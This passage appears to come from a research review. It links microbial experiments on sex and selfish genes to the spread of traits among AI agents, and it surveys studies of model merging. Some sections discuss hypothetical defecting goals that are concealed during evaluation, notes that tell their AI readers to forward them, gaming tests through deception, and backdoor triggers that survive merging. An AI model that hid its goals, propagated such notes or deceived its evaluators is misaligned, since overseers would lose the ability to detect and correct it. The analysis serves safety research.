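| Low | 32% | 29% | 3 points |

If exchange helped equally at both mutation rates, chance would produce a contrast this strong about 4 per cent of the time. The table also shows that thirty times as many mutations raised the gain by only 3 points without exchange, compared with 11 points when cells could recombine. Without exchange, most of the additional favourable mutations were apparently lost in competition with one another.

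To observe this competition directly, Cooper followed favourable mutations in a gene called *spoT*, which he found in six of the 16 populations with the high mutation rate. After first detection, the mutations took an average of 300 generations to fix in the four populations with exchange and 900 in the two without. With so few populations, the evidence for this difference is moderate. Two statistical tests give p-values of 0.018 and 0.066.

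The *spoT* mutations gave their carriers an advantage of about 9.4 per cent over the ancestor. Early in their spread, the advantage over other cells living at the same time was smaller, between 3 and 4 per cent on average, both with and without exchange. In the two populations without exchange, it later fell to −0.1 and −2.6 per cent because competing cells had acquired other favourable mutations. The carriers' fitness relative to the ancestor had not changed significantly. In these populations, the *spoT* mutations then fixed only because further favourable mutations arose in cells that already carried them. With exchange, the carriers' advantage did not change significantly.

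A trait's selection coefficient can therefore change sign while the trait stays the same. An operator who measured a defecting trait's advantage only once, early in its spread, could badly misjudge how it will fare in a population of isolated agents.

The experiment gives stronger evidence about how fast a favoured variant fixes than about how likely it is to fix. *spoT* mutations fixed in four of eight populations with exchange and two of eight without, but a difference at least this large in favour of exchange would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time. Exchange might also have helped by separating *spoT* mutations from harmful ones. Cooper could not rule this out, but he found enough variation in fitness for this to have a clear effect in only one of the three populations with exchange that he checked.

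### Which mutations fix in yeast

McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, examined harmful mutations that spread alongside beneficial ones more directly, by sequencing yeast as it evolved. They grew six sexual and 12 asexual populations, each descended from a single clone and with an effective size of about 100,000. The sexual populations mated every 90 generations, for 11 rounds in about 1,000 generations. The researchers used genetic markers to eliminate nearly all cells that had not mated.

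The sexual populations adapted significantly faster. Each consisted of two subpopulations, one per mating type, so their advantage might have come from mixing two groups of cells. To test this, McDonald and colleagues also grew asexual populations in two parts and mixed the parts every 90 generations. These adapted no faster than unmixed asexual populations, so mixing the cells did not help unless they also recombined their genes.

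The researchers sequenced four sexual and four asexual populations every 90 generations and found an average of 44 new mutations per population. In the asexual populations, groups of mutations from the same lineage rose and fell together. Once a mutation was common enough to detect, it was about equally likely to fix whether or not it changed a protein. Mutations that leave proteins unchanged usually have little effect on fitness, so many of those that fixed probably spread because they were in the same genomes as beneficial mutations. In the sexual populations, fewer mutations fixed, and the great majority of them changed a protein.

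This is consistent with the theoretical result that exchange leaves a neutral variant's overall chance of fixation unchanged. In a population of this size, drift alone would take on the order of 100,000 generations to fix a neutral mutation, about a hundred times the length of the experiment, so sex probably just delayed the fixation of neutral mutations until after the experiment ended.

McDonald and colleagues crossed evolved cells with their ancestors to find out which mutations were harmful. The crosses placed each mutation among many different combinations of the others. They grew the offspring for 70 generations and tracked which mutations became more or less common. Every group of mutations that fixed in an asexual population contained at least one favourable mutation, but some groups also contained significantly harmful ones. The researchers found no harmful mutation that had fixed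 in a sexual population.

One apparent exception was a mutation in the gene *MET2*, which fixed in a sexual population although it was harmful in the ancestor. The researchers found that it was beneficial in an evolved cell from that population, so its effect depended on the other mutations present. The same may be true of some of the other measured effects. Similarly, a defecting trait that looks harmful in the original version of an agent could be useful after the agent has changed in other ways.

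Mating once every 90 generations was evidently enough to separate most passenger mutations from the beneficial mutations that carried them. A variant with a 4 per cent advantage takes roughly 290 generations, or about three rounds of mating, to spread through 100,000 cells. Each time a cell with both variants mates with a cell that has neither, a passenger on another chromosome has an even chance of being separated from the beneficial mutation. After three such matings, only one line of descent in eight would still have the original pair.

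The experiment supports the theory's prediction about penalised traits, but four populations are too few to test the size of the predicted effect. In the theoretical example, exchange reduced a penalised trait's chance of fixation by a factor of millions. McDonald and colleagues also counted a mutation as fixed if its frequency was above 80 per cent in the last sample, so a few of these mutations could still have disappeared later.

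Some variants reached neither fixation nor extinction. Four sexual populations evolved an "adherent" type of cell that coexisted with the original type. The researchers sequenced two of these populations. In both, mutations in the gene *ERG3*, which produce the adherent type, stayed at intermediate frequencies because selection maintained both types. Other mutations passed between the two types by recombination and spread through the whole population. A defecting trait that does well only while it is uncommon could persist in the same way as the *ERG3* mutations.

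### Genes that spread through exchange itself

The yeast gene VDE has no obvious effect on the cell that carries it. When a cell has one chromosome with VDE and a matching one without it, VDE causes a cut in the second chromosome. The cell repairs the cut by copying the gene across, so more than half of the offspring inherit it.

Goddard, Greig and Burt (2001), in *Outcrossed sex allows a selfish gene to invade yeast populations*, followed the selfish gene VDE in six replicate outcrossed and inbred populations, all of which reproduced sexually. VDE rose from 21 to 55 per cent in four outcrossed generations but did not change in frequency under inbreeding. Sex alone was not enough for VDE to spread, because carriers also had to mate with non-carriers. Under inbreeding, a carrier's mate is a close relative that usually has VDE too, so there is rarely a chromosome without it to convert.

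These results allow a rough check of the growth condition for traits that promote their own transfer. In the model that best fitted the data, 82 per cent of individuals came from outcrossing, and 74 per cent of the offspring of mixed pairs inherited VDE, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary gene. While VDE is rare, each carrier therefore adds b = 0.39 new carriers per round of mating. If 21 per cent of the population carries VDE at the start, the predicted share after four rounds is 54 per cent, close to the 55 per cent observed.

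With b = 0.39, VDE could spread while rare even if it reduced its carriers' offspring by up to 28 per cent per round. But the inbred populations indicate that it changes the rate of cell division by less than 1 per cent. The experiment therefore confirms that a gene can spread without helping its carriers, but it doesn't show that a seriously harmful gene can.

Retrotransposons, transposable elements that copy themselves through RNA, are a better candidate for a harmful element because the mutations they cause are mostly damaging. In *Sex and the Spread of Retrotransposon Ty3 in Experimental Populations*, Zeyl, Bell and Green (1996) tested the prediction that such an element needs sex for its initial spread. They introduced the retrotransposon Ty3 at a frequency of 1 per cent into sexual and asexual populations of a yeast strain that lacked it. Ty3 became more common in two of the six asexual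 populations. Since mating could not have spread it there, the cells carrying it must have outgrown the others, perhaps because one of them had a favourable mutation. An increase in frequency therefore does not by itself show that an element spreads by transfer. The same caution applies to a suspicious note that becomes common among AI agents, because operators may have copied the agents that had it.

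Researchers also disagree about what happens to such elements after they spread. Bast, Jaron and colleagues (2019), in *Asexual reproduction reduces transposable element load in experimental yeast populations*, analysed yeast genomes from about 1,000 generations of evolution. They reported that transposable elements declined rapidly in asexual populations but stayed constant in sexual ones. Their simulations suggested that linkage could explain the difference. A mutation that makes cells cut out more of these elements benefits its carrier only by leaving fewer of them in the genome. Without sex, the mutation stays with the genome it has cleared, so selection favours the mutation more strongly.

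*Asexual Experimental Evolution of Yeast Does Not Curtail Transposable Elements* disputes that the decline occurred. It reports that the level of transposable elements stayed stable in both kinds of population, and attributes the earlier result to low sequencing coverage, which can make elements appear missing. The linkage explanation could still be right in principle, but this experiment is not good evidence for it.

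### Where sex did not speed adaptation

Parée and Teotónio conclude in their review, *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination*, that sexual populations generally adapt faster than asexual ones to new environments, especially harsh ones. Results are mixed in mild environments to which the organisms have already adapted. Zeyl and Bell (1997), in *The advantage of sex in evolving yeast populations*, found more adaptation with sex under such conditions. Gray and Goddard found no difference, and Renaut and colleagues found that sex lowered average fitness in green algae.

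In experiments by Goddard's group, sex had no effect on yeast grown at a mild 30°C but sped up adaptation at 37°C. According to Parée and Teotónio, selection may be too weak in mild conditions for genetic exchange to matter much. Alternatively, a population that has already adapted may have few favourable variants left to combine, so most of its remaining variation is harmful.

It is also unclear whether frequent sex is better than occasional sex. Kosheleva and Desai evolved yeast descended from two strains and found that populations that mated every 40 generations adapted about as much as those that mated every 120. Both did better than populations that never mated. In green algae from 12 to 15 wild strains, Kaltz and Bell found that a second round of sex improved adaptation but a third did not improve it further.

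The founders' history may partly explain this. Cooper's bacteria and McDonald's yeast started as nearly identical cells, so any useful combination of mutations had to arise during the experiment. Different wild strains already have combinations that past selection favoured, and sex between strains breaks some of them up. In several experiments with algae, fitness fell immediately after sex. In some of these, the sexual populations then adapted faster than the asexual ones because their members differed more in fitness, which gave selection more to act on. Measuring fitness only right after sex would miss this benefit.

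Where recombination occurs on a chromosome can matter as much as how often it occurs. A mutation in the *rec-1* gene of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* moves recombination towards the middle of the chromosomes, where there is less variation in fitness, without changing its total amount. Populations with the mutation therefore adapted less well. Selection still favoured the mutation, because it increased recombination near itself and spread with the good combinations that resulted. A change in how a population exchanges traits can therefore spread even if it slows the population's adaptation.

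### From microbes to AI copies

The reasoning behind these experiments does not depend on DNA. Neutral or harmful content in an agent's saved context can spread along with useful content, as mutations do in an asexual yeast genome. A note with an instruction to forward it can spread only to readers who do not yet have it, just as VDE can spread only through mating with yeast that lack it.

Ten thousand agents that start with the same weights and separate, empty memories resemble yeast descended from one clone, and the experimental evidence that exchange helps is strongest in such populations. Merging models fine-tuned by different developers is more like crossing wild strains, so an immediate loss of performance would not be surprising. Such a loss would not rule out recovery through selection among later merges.

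The analogy is weaker for averaged weights. In yeast, a single mating can remove a passenger from a line of descent, whereas averaging only dilutes it. The finding that no harmful mutation fixed in sexual yeast is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when agents copy separate notes, but not when developers average models.

Mutations in these experiments also arose at random and usually in one cell at a time, unlike an improvement that an agent designs or a mistake that many instances of one model make. The high mutation rate that Cooper used increased the number of different variants competing. No treatment produced the same variant in a large share of the population at once, so the experiments cannot show how much exchange matters when that happens.

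The microbial populations were also large, with effective sizes above 100,000 in Cooper's experiment, whereas a laboratory might maintain only three weight sets. Experiments with small populations gave conflicting results. In green algae, shrinking the population to a few cells reduced the advantage of sex, probably because it removed the differences that sex could combine. But in a virus that infects bacteria, genetic mixing was beneficial in populations that had passed through similar bottlenecks. An operator who seeds each new round from a handful of agents therefore cannot tell from these results whether exchange will matter more or less. Time also limits weight sets. Even the faster *spoT* mutations took 300 generations to fix, which would be 75 years at one training cycle every three months.

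In the experiments with yeast and bacteria, the cells that left descendants were mostly those that grew best, whereas AI operators choose which models and agents to copy. Experiments with fruit flies are more like the AI case because the researchers chose the parents. In one case that Parée and Teotónio describe, only 30 of 300 flies contributed to the next generation. Recombination made populations respond more strongly to such selection, whichever trait the researchers selected. By analogy, if operators choose agents by a test score, exchange among them should increase whatever raises the score, including the ability to do well on the test through deception.

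When fly breeders instead selected for an unchanging, intermediate number of bristles, the flies evolved less recombination. Parée and Teotónio explain that recombination between the best flies produced worse offspring. An operator who only wants to preserve how a group of agents behaves may similarly gain little from mixing their memories.

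## Experiments that merge models with different skills

Merging experiments test some of the same ideas directly on AI models. Most combine models that have learned different skills, because skills are easy to score. Gilestro goes furthest in treating such models as a population. He studies single merges, six generations of repeated merging, and what makes two models unable to merge.

### Merged specialists that beat their parents

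The Fisher–Muller effect predicts that exchange can unite useful variants from different lineages in one descendant. Gilestro looked for this effect in language models by training three adapters on the same frozen base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and then merging them. A program marked every answer right or wrong. With a base model of 0.5 billion parameters, the merged model averaged 0.65 accuracy on held-out questions over five training runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. With 7 billion parameters and three seeds, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. An unrelated base model with 1.7 billion parameters gave a similar result, 0.66 against 0.61.

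These scores are averages over all three kinds of task, so a merged model can beat every parent overall without matching any specialist at its own task. Only the merged models were competent at all three. With the 1.7-billion-parameter base, accuracy on the weakest kind of task was 0.32 after merging and 0.13 for the best specialist.

The merging method also affected how clear the result was. At 0.5 billion parameters, TIES merging beat the best specialist overall with a p-value of 0.006. Plain averaging was ahead in four of the five seeds, with a p-value of 0.09.

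### Averaging against routing

If averaging dilutes each parent's contribution, it should do worse than routing, which leaves the specialists unchanged. On deliberately hard tasks with the 7-billion-parameter base, the averaged model scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist, while routing scored 0.50 and was ahead in all three seeds. With the 1.7-billion-parameter base, averaging scored 0.17 and routing 0.33, and the averaged model did worse than the best specialist in every seed.

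On easy tasks, the two methods did equally well at 7 billion parameters. The base model could already do much of what these tasks required, so diluting the specialists' training lowered scores little. At 0.5 billion parameters, routing was ahead even on easy tasks. Gilestro concludes that routing's advantage depends on the gap between the averaged model's score and the score the specialists would get together if every question reached the right one. But in his tests every question did go to the specialist trained for it, so that gap is nearly the same as the advantage he measured. The advantage would be smaller with a router that made mistakes.

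Developers can also make many merges with different mixing proportions and keep the one that scores best on validation questions. On hard tasks, this beat a fixed blend in every seed, including one in which the fixed blend failed badly. But selecting by score would not remove a defecting trait that leaves the score unchanged.

### Six generations of merging

To test what happens when merged models become parents themselves, Gilestro followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations. In each generation, every lineage trained its adapter further on one new skill. The six skills, each from a public dataset, included science questions, yes/no questions and pronoun resolution. The training set had 300 examples of the new skill and, to prevent forgetting, 150 of skills the lineage had already learned. The lineages learned the skills in different orders, so early on each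 could give the others skills they lacked, but by the end all three had learned all six.

To merge, Gilestro averaged two adapters in the proportion that did best on validation questions. He compared several rules, with three seeds for each.

| Rule | Final accuracy on all six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.793 |
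| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

Populations that had to merge with other lineages did about as well as the other populations for three generations, but then their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Even on skills that a lineage had practised itself, accuracy fell to 0.24, while it stayed near 0.78 in the populations that never merged or could decline a merge.

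Optional merging avoided the collapse but had no lasting benefit. Lineages that could merge scored 0.68 at the start, against 0.60 for those that never merged, but the latter caught up. The final difference of 0.004 amounts to one or two answers on the 360-question test. A single model that learned all six skills without a partner reached 0.80, which Gilestro takes to be the most that one adapter can hold. Merging could only combine the skills sooner, because every lineage in this design eventually learned all six.

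Selection between lineages did not raise the final level either. After each generation, Gilestro replaced the lowest-scoring lineage with a copy of the highest-scoring one. This raised the average early, but the population ended at 0.804 without merging and 0.793 with optional merging. The same step could still spread a defecting trait quickly. If the best of three lineages has a trait that the tests do not measure, one replacement takes the trait from one third of the population to two thirds.

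### Why repeated merging stagnates or collapses

In *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found stagnation rather than the collapse that Gilestro found. They started with three fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and repeatedly merged the best performers. The top average score reached 68.72 in the second generation and then stopped rising. By then the best models had become very similar, with a *kinship* (the correlation between their weight changes from the shared base) above 0.9.

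This fits the theoretical result that exchange between nearly identical copies has no effect. When Hu and colleagues also merged the best model with a dissimilar one, the top score rose to 69.13 by the fifth generation. That gain is small, and merging less similar models was risky. Two merges between models with a kinship of about 0.57 scored almost four points below their parents' average.

The two experiments handled bad merges differently. Hu and colleagues returned each merged model to a pool that still contained its parents and then chose the best models from the pool, so a bad merge left no descendants. Under Gilestro's compulsory rule, the merged model replaced its parent however badly it performed, so the next generation inherited its defects.

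It is less clear why the merges became so bad. The collapse began around the time that partners ran out of new skills to offer. By then, the lineages had also learned two skills with conflicting answer formats. Both involved choosing between two options, but one required "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". Gilestro tested whether this conflict was responsible by changing the order in which the lineages learned the skills. When every lineage learned the conflicting pair first, accuracy dipped, recovered, and then collapsed from the fifth generation. When they all learned it last, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before the pair was introduced.

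In the second case, then, the conflict cannot have started the collapse. The adapters' training time and number of skills both grew with each generation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The better result from merging with an ancestor does not settle the question, because an ancestor uses the same answer formats as its descendant but its adapter has also trained for less time and holds fewer skills.

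### Conflicting conventions

Conflict can still ruin a merge by itself, as Gilestro's tests on pairs of models show. In one test, two language models learned conflicting *conventions*, his term for ways of answering a whole class of questions. They learned to sort lists in opposite directions when the prompt didn't specify one. When all the shared training was in conflict, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on these questions across three seeds, while each parent scored 0.23 to 0.25.

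Some loss is unavoidable because the parents sort in opposite directions, so any answer is wrong by one parent's convention. But a merged model that adopted one parent's convention would have done as well as that parent. The merged models did worse than both, so averaging did more than make them adopt one of the conventions.

Two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them then mixes up unrelated units. Experiments with small image classifiers rule this out as the reason that merging fails for networks trained on contradictory labels. Gilestro reordered and rescaled the units to match before averaging. For two networks that had learned the same labels from different random starts, this reduced the additional error from 0.04 to about 0.001. For two networks that had learned contradictory labels for the same images, the additional error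 stayed at about 0.50. As he increased the share of classes with contradictory labels, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

In a test without contradictory training, Gilestro trained pairs of networks on different classes of image for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared base had been trained. Each network forgot the classes that only the other had learned and scored about 0.50 on the full set, but the average of the two networks scored 0.955. Biologists use the term *reproductive isolation* when two lineages can no longer produce viable offspring together. In these paired tests, contradictory training produced a similar isolation, but long separation did not.

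### Predicting damage before a merge

If merges fail because the parent models conflict, asking both parents the same questions should predict the failure. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of specialists, made from 13 training conditions with three seeds each. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, some had trained on the same prompts without contradiction, and some had trained on separate tasks for different lengths of time. He defined damage as how much less accurate the merged model was than sending each task to the parent trained for it.

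The share of questions on which the parents disagreed had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the damage. When Gilestro left out each training condition in turn and predicted its damage from the others, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.40, which is useful for screening but much too weak for reliable forecasts. He had expected that counting only cases where both parents were confident would help, but it hardly changed the correlation (0.46). The distance between the parents' weight changes had no detectable relation to the damage, though the sample was too small to show that disagreement predicts significantly better than the weight measures.

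The test also revealed a confound that could mislead other studies. In an early version, the only pairs that shared prompts were the ones in conflict. Because models trained on the same prompts change their weights in similar ways, the similarity of the parents' weight changes looked like the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. When Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts harmlessly, the correlation fell to 0.03. This need not contradict the work on kinship, because Hu and colleagues found that kinship better predicted how much a merge would change performance than whether it would help.

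Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, likewise found that measures of conflict between weights predicted little. They merged eight specialists at a time and called it *merging collapse* when the merged model lost much of a specialist's ability. In two thirds of the 25 groups, the merged model performed more than 30 per cent worse than the specialist on at least one task. Losses depended strongly on the task. The merging method had no statistically significant effect, although one of the five methods lost about three times as much as the others on some models.

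One of Cao and colleagues' cases looks like a conflict of conventions, though they did not test this explanation. WNLI is a language test with two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter specialist scored 84.5 per cent, but the merged models scored 11 to 20 per cent under all five methods. A model can do that much worse than guessing only if it mostly gives the opposite answer or one that the scoring does not accept.

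Their own explanation is that the parents process the same input in incompatible ways. They measured the distance between the parents' hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally before it answers. In 28 merges of two models, this distance correlated with the loss for four of the five methods, while none of four measures of weight conflict correlated with it for any method. The reasoning resembles Gilestro's argument about conventions. If two parents' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, the merged model's hidden state must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. But a model can answer correctly from a different hidden state, so the distance doesn't set a fixed limit on accuracy.

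Researchers disagree about whether the partner matters at all. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue that whether an update survives merging depends mainly on the base model's existing knowledge. They trained 639 adapters, each correcting one factual error. An adapter survived merging better if the base model had already assigned the correct answer nearly as much probability as its top answer. The adapters that survived best did so whichever others the team merged them with.

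Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Demystifying Mergeability*, which studies 190 pairs of image models. A merge's success depended on both the partner model and the merging method. The most consistent predictor of success was whether the two tasks pulled the weights in similar directions during training.

The disagreement may come from the choice of updates. Adapters that each correct a different fact conflict little, so changing the partner should make little difference. Rahamim and colleagues also ran the partner test on adapters that had already survived every merge with randomly chosen partners, so the stability of these adapters is less surprising.

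Tests run after a merge can also miss damage. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured how far a merged model's predictions departed from the sum of its two parents' separate changes. They reported this interference as a percentage of the merged model's total change from the base. On programming prompts, merging a programming adapter with a safety adapter caused about 6 percentage points more interference than merging it with a mathematics adapter. On mathematics prompts, the two merges barely differed.

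The prompt format also mattered. The difference was 6.9 points on a public set of programming prompts. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the template used in training, and rose to 12.5 in a chat template that the adapters had never seen. A companion study attributes the fall to a larger total change, with the interference still present. Tests that ran the generated programs did not reliably show the difference either. An operator who judges merges by benchmark scores could therefore approve one that behaves differently when users phrase their requests another way.

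### Does longer training make models harder to merge?

Evidence conflicts on how training time affects merging. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, merged specialists after different amounts of training. For adapters on an image model, the accuracy of TIES merges fell from 66.9 per cent after 128 training steps to 50.7 per cent after 2,048, and the accuracy of plain averages fell from 65.4 to 60.3 per cent. When they trained all the weights instead of adapters, most merging methods still did worse after long training, but plain averaging did not.

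Horoi and colleagues trace the damage from merging to the way models memorize unusual examples. Models learn common patterns early and spend much of their later training memorizing difficult cases. This changes the weights in ways that do not combine well, so merging destroys much of what the models memorized. More than half of the examples that the specialists answered correctly but the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30 per cent.

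Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, agree with the earlier study about plain averaging of adapters but not about TIES. They merged five specialists in language models with up to 4 billion parameters. Averages lost 14 to 23 percentage points when the specialists were trained for five times as long as was best for each one alone. TIES merges did best when the specialists had trained past that point, with gains of 2.5 to 8.7 points. They suggest that their larger adapters and models explain the difference.

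Longer training improved merging in Gilestro's tests. When he trained pairs of language-model specialists on separate tasks for 12 passes through the data instead of one, the accuracy of their merges rose from 0.76 to 0.95. His result may differ from those of the other studies because he generated the tasks by rule, so they may have contained few odd examples to memorize, or because he merged two models at a time while the other studies merged five to eight. Both explanations are guesses. Because the studies disagree, it is also unclear whether the adapters' long training caused the collapse in his six-generation population.

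Kozodoi and colleagues also measured how often merged models refused harmful requests, a trait closer to a goal than to a skill. Only one of their five specialist models had trained on safety data. At 4 billion parameters, models merged by plain averaging refused at most 25.5 per cent of harmful requests, while those merged with TIES refused between 51 and 68.5 per cent. This is what we would expect if averaging dilutes a disposition that only one parent has, while TIES preserves the largest changes to that parent's weights.

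They also tried a method that adds specialists one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the merged model's score on skills. The resulting models refused no more than 23 per cent of harmful requests, possibly because the method left out the safety specialist. Selecting merges by skill can therefore unintentionally remove dispositions, including ones the developers wanted to keep.

### If goals behave like conventions

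Applying these results to defecting traits goes far beyond the evidence, mainly because Gilestro's models differed in skills and answer formats, not in goals. The six-generation experiment and the tests of conflicting conventions also come from a single-author preprint. Gilestro used language models with at most 7 billion parameters and three to five seeds per test, and he ran the six-generation population on only one base model. He discloses that AI models wrote the code and the first draft under his direction.

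A goal resembles a convention in that it determines how a model acts in a whole class of situations, and a model cannot fully pursue two opposing goals in the same situation. Goals may also behave like conventions when models are merged, though this is conjecture. If they do, a merge between a defecting model and an ordinary one would perform badly wherever the two parents would act differently. An operator who rejects damaged merges would then keep the defecting goal out of other lineages without knowing it existed.

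The same isolation would protect the trait from dilution in its own lineage. Its fate would then depend on which lineage the operator kept.

A defecting goal might also apply only in situations that the other parent's training never covered, such as an unexpected chance to obtain more computing time. It would then not conflict with anything the other parent had learned, and it could merge as smoothly as a new skill, weakened but without visible damage. Asking both parents the same questions would reveal the goal only if the questions covered those situations. A model that hid its goal during evaluation would agree with the other parent on every test question.

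Merging a model with an archived ancestor would halve the weight changes behind a goal that arose after the archive date, but an older goal would keep its full strength because both parents would have it. If Rahamim and colleagues' finding about facts also applies to goals, the goals most likely to survive merging are those the base model was already close to having.

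## Experiments that merge misaligned models or updates with aligned ones

Changes in a model's goals are hard to measure, so researchers who merge misaligned models with aligned ones test simpler traits, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, responds to a hidden trigger or gives harmful advice.

### Merging safe models with unsafe ones

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence that merging passes on misalignment as well as expertise. They merged general-purpose chat models, which refuse most harmful requests, with specialists in science, medicine or mathematics, which refuse fewer. To measure safety, they gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a separate model to count the safe answers.

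They tried several merging methods, including TIES. They chose the parents' proportions by a long manual search for the most accurate merge, by an automatic search guided by specialist questions, or by their own method, which added safety examples to the automatic search. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for TIES merges.

| Parents | Parents' scores | Manual search | Automatic search, specialist questions only | Automatic search with safety examples |
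|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9, 48.3 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong for the second row, where all three merges scored much closer to the safe parent than to the unsafe one. The scores of 61.6 and 49.1 are more worrying because those merges were less safe than any of their parents. When only specialist questions guided the automatic search, it did not reward merges for keeping refusals. The choice of questions also affected safety. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced generated medical questions with real ones, the Llama merge's safety score rose from 79.8 to 89.7, still without any safety examples.

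For their own method, they used an uncensored model to write harmful questions and collected the parents' refusals. They then searched for proportions at which the merged model reproduced both the refusals and the specialists' answers. This made the merges safer with little or no loss of accuracy. But the method only changes how much each parent contributes, so it needs at least one aligned parent, and the best merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH was still 13 points less safe than Mistral.

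Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, seem to find the opposite. Their method, MergeAlign, interpolates between the weight changes that made one model a specialist and those that made another aligned. The specialized medical and financial models became substantially safer and lost little or none of their skill.

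The two studies differ mainly in which parent they compare the merged model with. Hammoud and colleagues' merge of Llama 3 and OpenBioLLM scored 89.3 for safety, below Llama 3 (97.9) but far above OpenBioLLM (48.3), so merging weakened refusals in the Llama 3 lineage and strengthened them in OpenBioLLM's. A later method, *AlignMerge* (2025), tries to avoid the loss of safety by penalising changes to the weights in the directions that most affect aligned behaviour.

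*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their own base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. It varied the base model's share from 10 to 90 per cent. As this share rose, scores for avoiding toxic text fell, then levelled off near the base model's own score. Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

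The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model. That may be true of the merges it tested, but Hammoud and colleagues' results show that a merge can be less safe than its least safe parent. Testing each parent separately therefore doesn't establish that the merge is safe.

### Backdoors weaken as more models join the average

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It resembles a defecting goal that affects an agent's behaviour only in rare situations. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether averaging a backdoored model with other models would weaken the backdoor.

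In their main experiments, they used a small language model that classified text as positive or negative. One backdoor made the model label any text containing certain rare words as negative, and it worked every time. They averaged this model with clean models trained for the same task on other collections of reviews.

| Clean partners | Backdoored model's share | How often the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|
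| One | 1/2 | 78.0 to 99.5%, depending on the partner |
| Two | 1/3 | 22.3 to 53.8% |
| Three | 1/4 | 13.1% |

A clean model makes the same errors on 8.6 per cent of these inputs, so with three partners, when the backdoored model had a quarter of the weight, the backdoor had almost disappeared. At half weight it could work almost as well as in the original model, so its decline was far from proportional.

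The success rate also depended on the partner's training. A single clean partner trained on the same collection as the backdoored model reduced it to 59.3 per cent. The backdoor worked more often if the backdoored model had trained longer than its partner. When the backdoored model had made nine passes through the data and its partner three, the backdoor worked 67.3 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any combination of training lengths. Longer training probably changed the backdoored model's weights more, so merging in an equal share of a briefly trained partner diluted those changes less.

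Merging can weaken a backdoor even when none of the parent models is clean. When Arora and colleagues averaged five models that each had a different backdoor, the one triggered by rare words worked only 17.3 per cent of the time in the merged model. Each backdoor was present in only one of the five parents, so we should not expect the same result if most of them had the same backdoor.

### Errors that the parents share

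*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of several *reward models* to remove errors. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to give answers with high scores, and the model in training may learn to exploit any errors in the reward model. Ramé and colleagues trained the reward models from one starting point on the same data, but used different settings and a different data order for each.

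They explain the benefit with a simplified two-layer network. If a fraction p of the training runs learn to use a certain feature of the input, averaging the reward models' scores multiplies the feature's contribution by p. Averaging their weights multiplies it by p², because this dilutes both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that uses it. In a network with L layers, the factor becomes p^L. A feature that one run in ten has learned therefore keeps a tenth of its contribution when we average scores, but only a hundredth when we average the weights of a two-layer network. A feature that all runs have learned keeps its full contribution either way.

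This would make averaging a stronger filter against rare traits than you would expect from the 1/N dilution of the weight changes. The derivation assumes, among other things, that features do not overlap and that each run learns a feature either completely or not at all.

The results match the predicted direction. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25 per cent of the training labels, marking the worse of two answers as the better one. Averaging the weights of two reward models reproduced fewer of these false labels than averaging their scores, and did better on new kinds of data. In a test with clean labels, a model trained with an averaged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

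Averaging cannot remove an error that all the parents share. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested averaging on reward models that scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones. The bias increased during training, much faster than with two other designs meant to prevent reward exploitation.

### Emergent misalignment at different mixing weights

In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of harmful example makes a model misbehave much more widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code starts to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This resembles a changed goal more than a backdoor does, because it affects the model's behavior in many kinds of situations.

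Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how much misalignment survives merging. Their misaligned parents were adapters trained to give bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Each adapter gave harmful advice in its own field (the narrow trait) and misaligned answers to general questions (the broad trait). They averaged each one with a benign adapter, after rescaling the benign adapter so that both changed the weights by the same amount. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of its original level.

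| Misaligned adapter's share | If proportional | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), benign partner | Llama 3.1 (8 billion), benign partner | Qwen 2.5, partner also misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
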